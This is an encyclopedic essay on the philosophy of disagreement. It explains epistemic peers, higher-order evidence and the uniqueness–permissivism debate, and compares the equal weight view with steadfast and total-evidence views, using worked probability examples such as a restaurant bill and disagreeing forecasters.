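# Reasonable disagreement and the weight of expert opinion

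## What disagreement is and what makes someone a peer

The epistemology of disagreement is the philosophical study of how people should treat their beliefs once they learn that others disagree. The problem is old, but philosophers began to work on it as a group only in this century. Most of their work concerns a narrow case in which two people who seem equally able to judge a matter have looked at the same material and reached opposite conclusions. A related literature covers how people should treat the opinions of experts, who know far more about a field than most people and can answer new questions in it.

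Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, give the example of two expert weather forecasters who disagree about the weekend. One might put the chance of rain on Saturday at 70 per cent and the other at 30. Each knows and respects the other's record, and has to decide whether to keep her estimate, move it a little towards the other's, or move it to the midpoint. Someone planning a wedding for that Saturday has heard both forecasts, and also an uncle who farms nearby and is sure that it will stay dry. She has to decide how much weight to give each opinion. The two problems are connected, because how far a forecaster should move depends on how good she takes her colleague to be.

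### Facts, tastes and decisions

The percentages in the example are credences, or degrees of confidence that a claim is true. Credences run from 0 to 1, so the forecasters have credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in rain. Ordinary talk allows for only three attitudes: believing a claim, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. Credences capture finer differences. Two people may both believe that the planet is warming while one is much surer of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (Frances and Matheson, 2018) counts this difference in confidence as a disagreement too, though it notes that this stretches the word.

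All of this assumes there is a fact that people can be right or wrong about. If one wedding guest likes the cake and another finds it too sweet, neither has to be mistaken. Moral questions are harder to classify. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the philosopher Richard Feldman tells McGarvey (2011) that ethical disputes are no different from empirical ones if ethical questions have genuine answers. He thinks they do have answers, and that these are often extraordinarily hard to know.

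Disagreements about what to do need separate discussion for another reason. Frances and Matheson describe a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, and all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should probably suspend judgment about whether surgery is the better option. But she can't avoid choosing, because spending days deliberating means choosing against surgery for those days. She therefore has a reason to pick an option, but no reason to feel confident that it is the better one.

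### Peers, superiors and inferiors

An epistemic peer is someone as likely as oneself to be right on the question at hand. An epistemic superior is more likely to be right, and an epistemic inferior is less likely. Whether someone is a peer, superior or inferior depends on the question, so a forecaster may be a farmer's superior on whether it will rain on Saturday and the farmer's inferior on when to cut hay.

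Frances and Matheson list factors that affect how well placed a person is to judge a question: cognitive ability, the evidence the person brings to bear, background knowledge, time spent on the question, distractions, biases, attentiveness, and intellectual virtues. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* sorts such factors into evidence and intellectual resources, and counts freedom from bias among the resources. Advantages can offset one another, as when one forecaster has more experience but the other has spent two more hours on the charts. Some philosophers use "peer" more strictly, for people who have exactly the same evidence and are equal in every ability relevant to assessing it, a standard that almost no real pair meets.

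The looser definition lets in more people, but one often does not know whether a given person meets it. A neighbour who disagrees about whether property taxes will rise may know far more about local politics, or far less. Frances and Matheson suggest that such unknown cases call for the same response as disagreement with a known peer. In their analogy, two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but someone who cannot tell which of them is heavier has to plan as if they did. The analogy is imperfect because not knowing a neighbour's record is different from knowing that it is long and equal to one's own. Chen and Worsnip point out in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that dissent from a person one knows little about is rather weak evidence that one has reasoned badly.

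"As likely to be right" is also ambiguous, as Frances and Matheson illustrate with a pair of cases. In the one about global warming, a person we can call Ruth is confident that it is happening. She has not yet heard Taylor's opinion, but she knows that Taylor understands the expert consensus about as well as she does, respects it about as much, and has formed a view from it. So she thinks the two of them are equally likely to judge the matter correctly. But if asked what she would conclude if Taylor denied global warming, Ruth will say there is over a 95 per cent chance that Taylor is the one in error. Taylor is Ruth's *likelihood peer*, because Ruth rates them equal before hearing what Taylor thinks, but not her *conditional peer*, because Ruth does not rate them equal on the supposition that they disagree.

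The homework case comes out differently. Janice and Danny took the same mathematics classes and nearly always got the same grades. When their homework answers differed, Janice turned out to be right 40 per cent of the time, Danny 40 per cent, and neither of them 20 per cent. Danny now works out a new problem. Before he hears Janice's answer, he already thinks that if it differs from his, hers is as likely to be right as his own. Janice is therefore his conditional peer as well as his likelihood peer. (The record also suggests a figure. Once their answers differ, Danny's credence in his own should be about 0.4 and not 0.5, because sometimes both of them are wrong.)

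Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, builds the conditional sense into his definition of a peer, and one of his examples suggests that few people then qualify. Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann may think Beth is quick and well informed, but they have already argued about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth got most of them wrong. She therefore expects Beth to be the one who is wrong if they disagree about abortion, so she does not count Beth as a peer on that question. If Ann may use her own verdicts on related disputes in this way, most of her peers on controversial matters will be people who already agree with her.

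### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Another person's opinion can matter to someone who has already examined the evidence herself, partly because it may be higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable her reasoning is rather than about the question itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a standard example. A pilot called Aisha correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a condition that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She also knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time.

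The altimeter reading doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Many philosophers nonetheless hold that Aisha should now be much less sure that she has enough, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others reply that the gauges support the same conclusion as before, so she should stay as confident about the fuel as she was. They then have to explain why her confidence looks so unreasonable.

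*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) uses an updated weather forecast as an example of ordinary evidence. The update may require someone to lower her credence in sun tomorrow, but it gives her no reason to think that she reasoned badly when she formed her earlier credence.

A peer's dissent can work like the altimeter. If the second forecaster reads the same charts the other way, perhaps the first has misread them. Chen and Worsnip argue that dissent is also ordinary evidence, as testimony is. A reliable person's belief that Saturday will be dry is some evidence that it will be, whether or not the hearer has already made up her mind. Learning that she reasoned badly does not show her that her conclusion is false, since bad reasoning can reach true conclusions. But a reliable person's contrary opinion counts directly against the conclusion, even if that person is not a peer, as long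 as she does better than chance. So a philosopher who denies that higher-order evidence should change anyone's beliefs about the world still has to take account of what other people think.

### Can the same evidence support two answers?

A peer's dissent is evidence of bad reasoning only if there is something wrong with drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. Chen and Worsnip lay out the argument from disagreement to irrationality. Two people who share their evidence and both respond to it rationally will arrive at the same attitude. Two peers who disagree have the same evidence but different attitudes, so at least one of them has responded irrationally. Since neither is more likely than the other to have done so, each should think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that she has.

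The weak point is the opening premise. It applies what Feldman calls the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any particular proposition. *Permissivism* is the denial of this thesis, the view that the same evidence can leave more than one attitude reasonable.

Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* examines a claim he heard from students of differing religious views in a class he taught, that reasonable people can disagree. He counts a belief as reasonable only if the evidence adequately supports it, so avoiding obvious blunders or benefiting from the belief is not enough. He concludes that peers who have fully shared their evidence cannot hold opposed beliefs and both be reasonable, and that neither can reasonably keep her own belief while granting that the other's is reasonable too.

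Feldman's main example is a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime, comparably strong evidence that Righty did, and knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman says that she should suspend judgment rather than settle on either man, because the evidence against each suspect is evidence that the other is innocent. That seems right, but it proves less than he needs. A permissivist can agree that suspending judgment is the only reasonable response when the evidence is evenly balanced. She denies only that every body of evidence permits just one reasonable response. Gideon Rosen, whom Feldman quotes, points to divided juries and to palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and sees no need to call anyone irrational.

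A permissivist would naturally explain such disagreement by saying that people weigh the same facts differently. One detective may think embezzlement is a better sign of guilt, while another thinks an adulterous affair is. Feldman replies that if the detectives have reasons for their weightings, they can share them and settle which factor matters more. If they have no reasons, neither is entitled to the conclusion that rests on her weighting. He extends the reply to worldviews, comparing their holders to travellers at a fork that the map does not show. Each traveller may reasonably take a road, but may not reasonably believe that it is the right one.

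The two sides disagree most about whether a person must justify how she weighs evidence. Feldman holds that she must. But the reasons she gives also need weighing, and everyone eventually runs out of reasons. A permissivist can conclude that some starting points are acceptable without further argument. If Feldman's demand applies at every step, it threatens far more than religious belief.

Feldman also considers evidence that people cannot share, such as a religious experience or the strong sense that the arguments come out in one's favour. He imagines two people with equally good eyesight looking at a university quad, where one seems to see the dean and the other sees nobody. Before they speak, each is reasonable to believe what they seem to see. Once they compare notes, each knows that something odd is going on but has no reason to think the other is at fault, so both should suspend judgment.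 Similarly, he argues, a theist and an atheist each know that the other has a private conviction, and neither may favour a conviction just because it is her own.

Two verdicts remain. In some disputes, such as the one over astrology, the evidence plainly favours one side and the other is unreasonable. Feldman thinks both sides should often suspend judgment in the hard moral, political, scientific and religious disputes between thoughtful people. He does not say which verdict fits the dispute about God, and he concedes that the argument challenges his own complacent atheism.

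The question of uniqueness is still open. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* lists three ways defenders of uniqueness can explain away an apparent counterexample: the parties do not really have the same evidence; the evidence supports a single imprecise attitude that covers both of their opinions; or one of them has made a mistake. On the other side, *Plausible Permissivism* examines the usual motives for uniqueness, including the hope of consensus and the fear of arbitrary influences on belief, and concludes that each either misunderstands permissivism or begs the question. Permissivists also disagree about how permissive to be. According to *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026), the arguments for letting two people differ on the same evidence also support letting a single person take either view. That position is less comfortable because that person might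 then change their mind without learning anything.

How plausible it is that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude depends largely on how finely attitudes are divided. It is fairly plausible that the same evidence can't justify one person in believing a claim and another in disbelieving it, but much less plausible that the evidence about Saturday's weather permits a credence of 0.62 and forbids 0.63.

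### Bayes' rule

Probability theory helps to locate where two careful people might differ. Bayes' rule describes how a credence should change when new evidence comes in, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

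odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Two people can apply this rule correctly and still end up with different odds if they started with different odds. A permissivist can say that rational people may differ only in their starting odds, and agree that the likelihood ratio is the same for everyone. But this may not be enough to defend the strongest form of permissivism, on which the same evidence can justify belief in one person and disbelief in another. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* argues against this form, assuming only that it is an objective matter whether the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

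The rule also explains the case of Ruth and Taylor. Let Ruth's credence that global warming is happening be 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose first that Taylor has judged the matter independently, and that people like her get such questions right 95 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. Taylor would then deny global warming with probability 0.05 if it is happening and 0.95 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of her denial is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19. Multiplying 19 by 1/19 gives odds of 1 to 1, so Ruth's credence should fall to 0.5.

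But Taylor relied on the same expert consensus as Ruth, and if that consensus were mistaken it would almost certainly have misled her too. Her denial therefore has about the same low probability, say 0.02, whether or not global warming is happening. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so Ruth's odds stay at 19 to 1 and she remains 95 per cent sure that Taylor is wrong. Taylor's overall chance of being right is much the same in both versions, 95 per cent in the first and about 93 in the second, but only in the first are her mistakes independent of Ruth's.

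## The case for giving a peer's opinion equal weight

On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count for as much as one's own. The standard illustration comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, whom we can call Nora and Sam, work out the shares in their heads. Nora is confident that each person owes $43, and Sam is just as confident that each owes $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, Sam has been right as often as Nora. Neither has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as sure of tonight's sum as they usually do.

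Christensen thinks Nora should now be much less confident in $43 and should consider $45 about as likely. Even philosophers who reject the equal weight view usually accept this verdict. They disagree about why it is correct and how many other disputes are like it.

### The argument in steps

1. *Symmetry.* Leaving tonight's calculations aside, Nora has no more reason to expect a mistake from Sam than from herself.
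2. *Independence.* In judging which of them is more likely to be wrong, Nora must not rely on the calculation that Sam disputes.
3. So Nora should think that Sam's answer is as likely to be right as hers.
4. *From reliability to credence.* Nora's credence in an answer should match how likely she should think it is that the person who reached it got it right.
5. So Nora should be no more confident in $43 than in $45.

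Without Independence, Nora could argue that the shares are $43, that Sam denies this, and that Sam has therefore made a mistake. *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* points out that a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts in the same way. Nora also has a more direct reason not to use her calculation to judge who is wrong. Before the bill came, she would have said that if she and Sam disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong, and she knew then that she would have a convincing calculation in mind. Having one now therefore gives her no new reason to think the mistake is Sam's. In Christensen's comparison, two watches of the same make with equally good records show 4:10 and 4:20, and nobody would trust the first more just because she was wearing it.

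Someone who rejects step 4 might say that Nora should doubt her arithmetic but stay sure of $43, as some philosophers say about Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin separates this step from the rest by restating the view as four claims: the two people are equally well placed to be accurate; Independence holds; in an actual disagreement both beliefs deserve equal weight; and evidence of one's own unreliability bears on the belief itself. The last claim covers every kind of higher-order evidence, so anyone who objects to it is objecting to far more than the equal weight view. Justin thinks that if higher-order evidence should change beliefs at all, the equal weight view probably follows. Rejecting step 4 also wouldn't let Nora ignore Sam, because his answer is ordinary evidence against hers as well.

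None of the steps mentions the uniqueness thesis, though Christensen once thought it was closely linked to the case for equal weight. He imagined two doctors who share all their evidence about a gravely ill patient. One has 65 per cent confidence in the simpler of two theories, and the other has 65 per cent confidence in the theory that fits the data slightly better. The first doctor's theory calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thought it would be wrong for her to order it while granting that the evidence supported her colleague's opinion just as well. He later told the interview site 3:16 that he had completely changed his mind about the link. The restaurant case gives a reason for equal weight that doesn't depend on uniqueness. Only one share is correct, so at least one of the diners is wrong, whether or not both reasoned acceptably.

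### Elga's rule

Elga states the view as a rule that also covers advisers who are not peers. When someone learns that an adviser disagrees with her, her credence that she is right should equal her prior credence that she would be right, given that the two of them disagreed in circumstances like these. "Prior" means before she thought the question through or heard the adviser's answer. If she thought it through years before they met, she can instead set that thinking aside and ask how reliable she considers each of them.

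The circumstances include whatever she has learned about how the two of them reached their answers. Suppose she knows that her friend reasons badly in hot weather, and would have said beforehand that if they disagreed on a hot day, there was an 80 per cent chance that he was the one in error. When they do disagree on a hot day, she should be 80 per cent confident that he is wrong. But the circumstances can't include the steps of her own calculation, because she would then have to settle the disputed question before she could apply the rule.

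Applying the rule to Nora and Sam takes only simple arithmetic. In this example, Nora is right 90 per cent of the time, her mistakes and Sam's are independent, and the two never give the same wrong answer. The table shows the results if Sam is also right 90 per cent of the time and if he is right only 60 per cent of the time.

| | Sam right 90% of the time | Sam right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
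| Only Nora right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Only Sam right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Any disagreement | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Nora right, given disagreement | 0.09 ÷ 0.19 = 0.47 | 0.36 ÷ 0.46 = 0.78 |
| Sam right, given disagreement | 0.09 ÷ 0.19 = 0.47 | 0.06 ÷ 0.46 = 0.13 |

If Sam is as reliable as Nora, her credence in her answer falls from 0.9 to 0.47. Sam's answer is equally likely to be right, and there is a chance of about 0.05 that both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two people who disagree can't both be wrong, so each would be right with probability 0.5. With the weaker Sam, Nora's credence falls to 0.78. If he were right 99 per cent of the time, it should fall to about 0.08. The name "equal weight" therefore fits the rule only when it is applied to peers.

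The equal-weight rule also differs from averaging. Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* describes a doctor who is 0.97 confident that a dosage is correct and learns that an equally good colleague has independently reached 0.96. Averaging would lower her confidence to 0.965, but she should become more confident, because a second competent person has checked the question and reached the same conclusion. If both doctors started from even odds and their judgments are independent, their odds multiply to give 97/3 × 96/4 = 776 to 1, a credence of about 0.999. The gain is smaller if the two are prone to the same mistakes.

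Elga accepts that if ninety-nine people whom Nora counts as peers independently reach some other answer, their opinions should far outweigh hers. Applied to every question, this reasoning leads to what Gregory Lewis calls strong modesty, on which one's own view counts as just one among many. It also invites the objection that the equal weight view undermines itself, since many able philosophers reject it.

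### Favouring oneself

Elga's main argument is that giving one's own opinion extra weight would let people conclude too easily that they are better judges than their peers. Suppose two friends watch a horse race, and one thinks Horse A won while the other thinks Horse B did. Suppose also that the first may reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she is right, although she had no reason beforehand to think herself the better judge. Now let them judge a long series of races and compare verdicts without ever learning the results. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about seventy and be nearly certain that she has the better record. She would then have strong evidence that she is the better judge, merely from noting where her friend disagreed with her.

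Elga calls this absurd, and just as absurd if she really is the better judge. It is like testing one's colour vision by looking at many walls and noting that each is the colour it looks.

Justin reports that David Enoch is willing to accept the consequence. Enoch argues that everyone has to start from her own beliefs, and that a person who may trust herself only as far as her checked record allows will soon be a sceptic about everything. Justin answers that trusting one's faculties although they sometimes fail is different from continuing to trust them when there is evidence that somebody has made a mistake. This seems a fair answer, since Nora can still rely on her arithmetic on evenings when nobody contradicts her.

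Christensen adapts a more troublesome case from Thomas Kelly. In a meteorology seminar, a student meets a stranger who sounds sensible. They disagree about one claim, then another, and eventually about two dozen largely unrelated ones. The student seems entitled to conclude that the stranger is bad at meteorology, but this looks like the inference that Elga rules out.

Christensen thinks the student is entitled to it, and explains why with a comparison. Suppose 99 per cent of almanacs are 98 per cent accurate, while the rest come from a shoddy publisher and are 1 per cent accurate. The student is sure that her almanac is a good one but knows nothing about the stranger's. Assume also that each claim is either true or false and that errors are independent. When the two almanacs disagree on one claim, her confidence in her almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to 0.60. If they also disagree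 on a second claim, her confidence about the first should recover to 0.93. By the seventeenth disagreement it should be above 0.999, because two good almanacs would almost never differ so often.

Disagreement can show that one source is better than another if there was already some reason to trust that source more. The student had such a reason because she knew where her almanac came from, but Elga's race-watcher had no similar knowledge about herself. Christensen thinks that people often do have such a reason, because each person can be more confident that she is not hopelessly confused than that a stranger is not, though people who are hopelessly confused presumably feel much the same confidence.

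### Answers too absurd to take seriously

Independence looks wrong when the other person's answer is ridiculous. In a variant that Christensen discusses, Sam says each person owes $450. Five shares of $43 come to $215, so his figure for one share is more than twice the whole bill, and Nora can surely ignore him. But her natural reason for ignoring him, that a share can't exceed the total, is also her reason for thinking $450 is wrong.

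Being very confident doesn't entitle someone to ignore a peer who disagrees. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, each bearing three numbers whose sum is the entry. Nora adds up the numbers on a friend's ticket, finds that they don't match the winning number, and is almost certain that the ticket lost. Sam adds them up and says that it won. Suppose each of them gets such sums wrong one time in a hundred, and a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. Then the chance that the ticket won and Nora made a mistake is about the same as the chance that it lost and Sam's mistake happened to produce the winning number. If Sam is sincere, Nora's credence that the ticket won should rise from far below one in a million to about a half.

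Christensen argues that the difference lies in the reasoning on each side. Nora can rule out $450 with a common-sense check that hardly ever goes wrong, and she has good reason to doubt that Sam did the same check. She can use that fact about her reasoning without using the reasoning itself. Elga applies his rule to a similar case, $28 against $280. Before calculating, Nora would have said that if Sam's answer ever struck her as insane, she was probably right. She loses this advantage if she learns that her answer strikes him as equally insane and that in past disputes of this sort, sometimes she was right and sometimes he was.

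Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa use a version in which Sam's answer isn't outlandish. Nora does the sum on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a good calculator, getting $43 every time. She has seen Sam writing and pressing keys too, and he says he got $45 every time. Many people think that Nora should hardly change her view. Lackey attributes this to Nora's high justified confidence combined with *personal information*, meaning what Nora knows about her own state of mind and can't know about Sam's, and concludes that Independence is false.

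Christensen accepts the part about personal information but rejects the conclusion. Two clear-headed and sincere people who check so carefully almost never get different answers, so when they do, one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. Nora can rule this out for herself with much more confidence than she can for Sam. She could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so her reasoning doesn't depend on her sum.

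Some invented figures make it clearer why, on Christensen's account, Nora's personal information gives her so little help in the original case. Suppose the chance that something strange has gone on is 1 in 1,000 for Sam and, given what Nora knows about herself, 1 in 10,000 for her. If each also makes an ordinary slip one time in ten, then when they disagree, her answer is right with probability 0.476 and his with probability 0.471. If careful checking cuts ordinary slips to 1 in 100,000, hers is right with probability 0.90.

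In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong objects that Lackey's position, on its most straightforward reading, has personal information always break the tie, so people with high justified confidence could be dogmatic towards their peers. The objection has less force against Christensen, for whom personal information matters only where ordinary mistakes are very rare, which excludes politics and philosophy.

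Kelly has another counterexample, in which a colleague turns out to deny the Holocaust. Justin retells it with the Black Death. Rory, a copy-editor, mentions an article about the plague to Max, whom she regards as her equal in general historical knowledge. Max seems sober and alert, but he says the plague never happened. On Christensen's approach, Rory may still dismiss him, because he is far more likely to be joking or to have lost a bet than to have honestly misread the evidence. Kelly finds this artificial, since the obvious reason to dismiss Max is the overwhelming evidence for the plague, and it seems perverse to forbid Rory to use it. Justin agrees that people don't naturally reason in Christensen's way, but adds that natural reasoning can beg the question.

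### Narrower versions of Independence

Lord (2013) argues in *From Independence to Conciliationism* that no story about jokes or drugs can save Independence as it stands. In Lord's example, Priscilla, who sorts mail at the post office, believes that Adams lives at 10 Maple Street because Adams gets a lot of mail there. The new tenant knows that Adams has moved out. Under Independence, the tenant may point out that she has more evidence than Priscilla, but she may not say what it is.

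This seems decisive against the principle as written, which covers disagreement with anyone. It weakens the argument about the bill less, because Nora and Sam have seen the same figures. Lord grants that a principle restricted to peers would still support the equal weight view and has no uncontroversial counterexamples, but he doubts it too, because it is unsupported. Part of the appeal of Independence was that it explained why a non-expert is wrong to dismiss experts, and a principle about peers doesn't cover that case.

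Justin narrows the principle in another way, so that a person must set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question. Max is Rory's peer on common historical knowledge, so she can't argue that everyone learns about the Black Death at school. She can cite the magazine article, which goes beyond common knowledge and which Max may well not have read. But her right to dismiss him then depends on the article, and Justin concedes that there is a problem if Max has read it too. Someone who knows about the plague only from school surely needn't take Max seriously either, but would have to fall back on the explanation that Kelly finds artificial.

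The wording is also ambiguous. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular piece of reasoning or any reasoning of that type. Nora could redo the sum and cite the new result in support of her original answer if the phrase means the particular piece of reasoning, but not if it means the type. Christensen (2018) himself grants that the idea of such principles is "problematic in several ways".

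### When nearly everything is in dispute

Christensen imagines meeting a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded, and that he learned this from Elvis, whose image appeared in his waffle. The man disputes almost everything his listener believes, including that she is a reliable thinker. If she sets those disputed beliefs aside, she has almost nothing left to judge him by. A rule that required her to give way whenever she lacked independent reason to think herself better placed would therefore lead her to doubt nearly everything.

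Christensen therefore reverses the requirement. A person must give way only as far as she has good independent reason to think that the other person is as well informed as she is and as likely to have reasoned correctly. Nora has evidence about Sam from years of shared dinners, while the listener has no comparable evidence about the man in the hat.

The change matters for Ann and Beth, whose dispute about abortion extends to souls, rights and much else. Elga holds that once Ann sets aside the whole cluster of issues, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be, so his rule does not apply to the wider dispute. Christensen doubts this, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. On his version, Ann's reason to revise her view weakens gradually as the dispute widens, because she has less left to judge Beth by. That is easier to believe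 than a sudden point at which Ann has no opinion of Beth. But it means that a friend who disagrees with Ann only about abortion should lower her confidence more than one who also rejects most of her reasons.

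## The case for holding to one's own view

Under the equal weight view, Nora should judge her disagreement with Sam about the bill by what she knew about the two of them beforehand, whether or not she did the sum correctly. Many philosophers think that whether she reasoned correctly should matter, at least on harder questions. Some hold steadfast views, on which a person may sometimes keep her confidence after learning that a peer disagrees. Others think she must move toward her peer's opinion, but may stop short of the midpoint between their opinions if she reasoned well.

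### What becomes of the original evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, imagines two peers, here called Vera and Hugh, who have studied the same large body of evidence about a hypothesis. Vera's credence in it is 0.2 and Hugh's is 0.8. Kelly stipulates that the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely and that 0.2 is the reasonable credence. Vera reached it because she saw what the evidence showed, while Hugh badly overestimated the evidence. Before they meet, only Hugh has reason to change his mind. Once they have met, on the equal weight view, each should move by 0.3, to 0.5.

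Kelly agrees that Hugh should come down, and even that Vera should go up a little, but he objects to their moving equally far. After the meeting they have three pieces of evidence: the original material, Vera's response to it (0.2), and Hugh's response (0.8). On the equal weight view, the two responses alone determine the right answer, which would be 0.5 whatever the original material showed.

The result is stranger when both peers are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference at 0.8, and on this view 0.8 is then reasonable and anything lower is unreasonable. (If they started from even odds and treat each other as independent confirmation, like the two doctors who agreed about a dosage, they end up at about 0.95.) Kelly doubts that people can make a belief rational so easily. A defender might say that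 a reasonable belief requires both splitting the difference and having read the evidence correctly. But then Vera's 0.5 is reasonable and Hugh's 0.5 is not, although they now have the same evidence.

Kelly also considers Vera's position before she has heard anyone else's opinion. If the opinions of two or three peers override the original evidence, he sees no principled reason why her opinion alone shouldn't do so too. Whatever credence Vera formed would then be reasonable simply because she had formed it.

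One answer to this last argument is that Independence requires Vera to set her reasoning aside only when someone has questioned it, and so far nobody has. A defender can also say that the original evidence still affects the final answer through the two opinions. Vera's 0.2 is her reading of the evidence, so if she adds the evidence again as she reads it, she counts her own reading twice. That seems right as advice to Vera, who can't judge the evidence independently of her own reading. It does less to explain why two people who have both misread the evidence should count as reasonable once they have compared their opinions.

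Kelly has a further objection, which he chooses not to rely on. If permissivism is true, one person might reasonably have a credence of 0.7 and another a slightly lower one, with each already knowing that the other's is reasonable too. It is hard to see why meeting should require either of them to change their credence. Justin answers, as with the restaurant bill, that what matters is whether someone is wrong, not whether they were irrational. This answer works less well for small differences in credence, which give neither person much reason to suspect a mistake.

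### The total evidence view

In an earlier paper, Kelly (2006) came close to holding that only the original evidence matters. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that when his judgment conflicts with another mind's, "there must be error somewhere". Kelly resisted the conclusion that both parties must therefore lose confidence. He argued that how far each should move depends on whose opinion better reflected the evidence they started with. On the simplest version of this position, Vera may ignore Hugh altogether, but Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, points out that Kelly conceded that many opposing peers, or superiors, would require some movement.

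Kelly now rejects the simple version because of cases like this one. A mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and because she sees that it is, she is rightly almost certain of it. She then shows it to a respected colleague, who studies it carefully and says it is unsound. Other colleagues independently say the same, until nobody else accepts the proof. Although everyone else is wrong, Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain. And if the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's should lower it slightly. Otherwise she could ignore each verdict in turn and remain as certain as she was at the start.

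When someone has found a valid proof, her colleagues' verdicts on it still matter, because people who reason well can't always tell that they have. Kelly compares her to someone who makes a flawless plan while drunk and still has reason to distrust it. But a proof is about as strong as evidence gets, and he thinks one colleague's failure to follow it should not cancel the support it gives her conclusion.

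On Kelly's total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence from other people's opinions. For Vera and Hugh, the reasonable credence is the same and lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Their opposing opinions raise it above 0.2 rather than cancelling out, because a larger share of their evidence is now evenly balanced. Kelly gives no formula for the exact figure. As more peers join in, their opinions count for more, and with enough of them the reasonable credence is nearly the same as on the equal weight view.

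Kelly's view is hard to apply. Hugh sincerely thinks the evidence supports 0.8. If both try to follow Kelly's view, Vera might settle on 0.35 and Hugh on 0.65, each believing that the other has misread the evidence. Kelly can say that only Vera has responded to the evidence correctly, and that may be true. But this doesn't help Hugh, and it helps Vera only if she has some sign that she is the one who reasoned well.

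### Insight that one cannot share

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whose ability he greatly admired, knew all his arguments and disagreed. Van Inwagen tentatively suggested that he had some insight into the question that he could not put into words and that Lewis lacked. If so, the two did not really have the same evidence.

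The obvious reply is that Lewis could say the same. Feldman's case of the dean in the quad was meant to make this point. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because van Inwagen's sense of insight is evidence for his view only to the extent that people have that feeling more often when they are right. If Lewis had a sense of insight too, it was evidence for the other side in the same way.

Kelly's remarks about the proof suggest a way to resist. He notes that good and bad reasoning can feel identical from the inside without justifying their conclusions equally. A person with real insight may have better grounds than someone with a convincing illusion of it. That may show that van Inwagen's belief was better supported than Lewis's before they compared notes, but it doesn't help van Inwagen tell whether he has the insight or the illusion. A checked record could help. A chess master who "just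 sees" that a move is bad, and is usually right, has good reason to trust the impression even if she can't explain it, but nobody has a comparable record on free will.

### The first-person point of view

David Enoch objects that the equal weight view requires Nora to treat herself and Sam as two instruments with known rates of error, like the watches in Christensen's comparison. He thinks nobody can regard herself only in this way, because she has to use her own beliefs to judge how reliable any instrument is.

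Justin argues that Nora may treat Sam as a peer only if she has good reason to think he is one, and her main reason is his record. (If she demoted him arbitrarily, she could not then use his low standing to ignore him.) Tonight's disagreement is part of that record, and she has to decide how to count it. From her point of view, she is comparing the fact that the share is $43 with Sam's belief that it is $45, rather than comparing two beliefs. She can therefore count the disagreement as a mistake of Sam's and think him a little less reliable. Enoch admits that this begs the question against Sam, but he thinks it is unavoidable.

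He thinks Nora may become less sure of her answer, of her own reliability and of Sam's, as long as she loses more confidence in Sam's reliability than in her own. He doesn't conclude that she may ignore Sam. How much confidence she loses depends on her other evidence, and he offers no general rule.

Justin replies that this counts the disagreement twice. Nora should lower her confidence in $43 if she treats the disagreement as a sign that she may be wrong, but if she treats it as Sam's mistake, she has already accounted for it and has little reason to lower her confidence as well. His objection seems mistaken, because one piece of evidence can properly change several opinions at once. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, and Nora thinks that she and Sam are each equally likely to be a good judge, right 95 per cent of the time, or a poor one, right 60 per cent of the time. If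 their errors are otherwise independent and they disagree, her credence in her own answer should fall from 0.775 to 0.5, and her credence that Sam is a good judge from 0.5 to 0.36.

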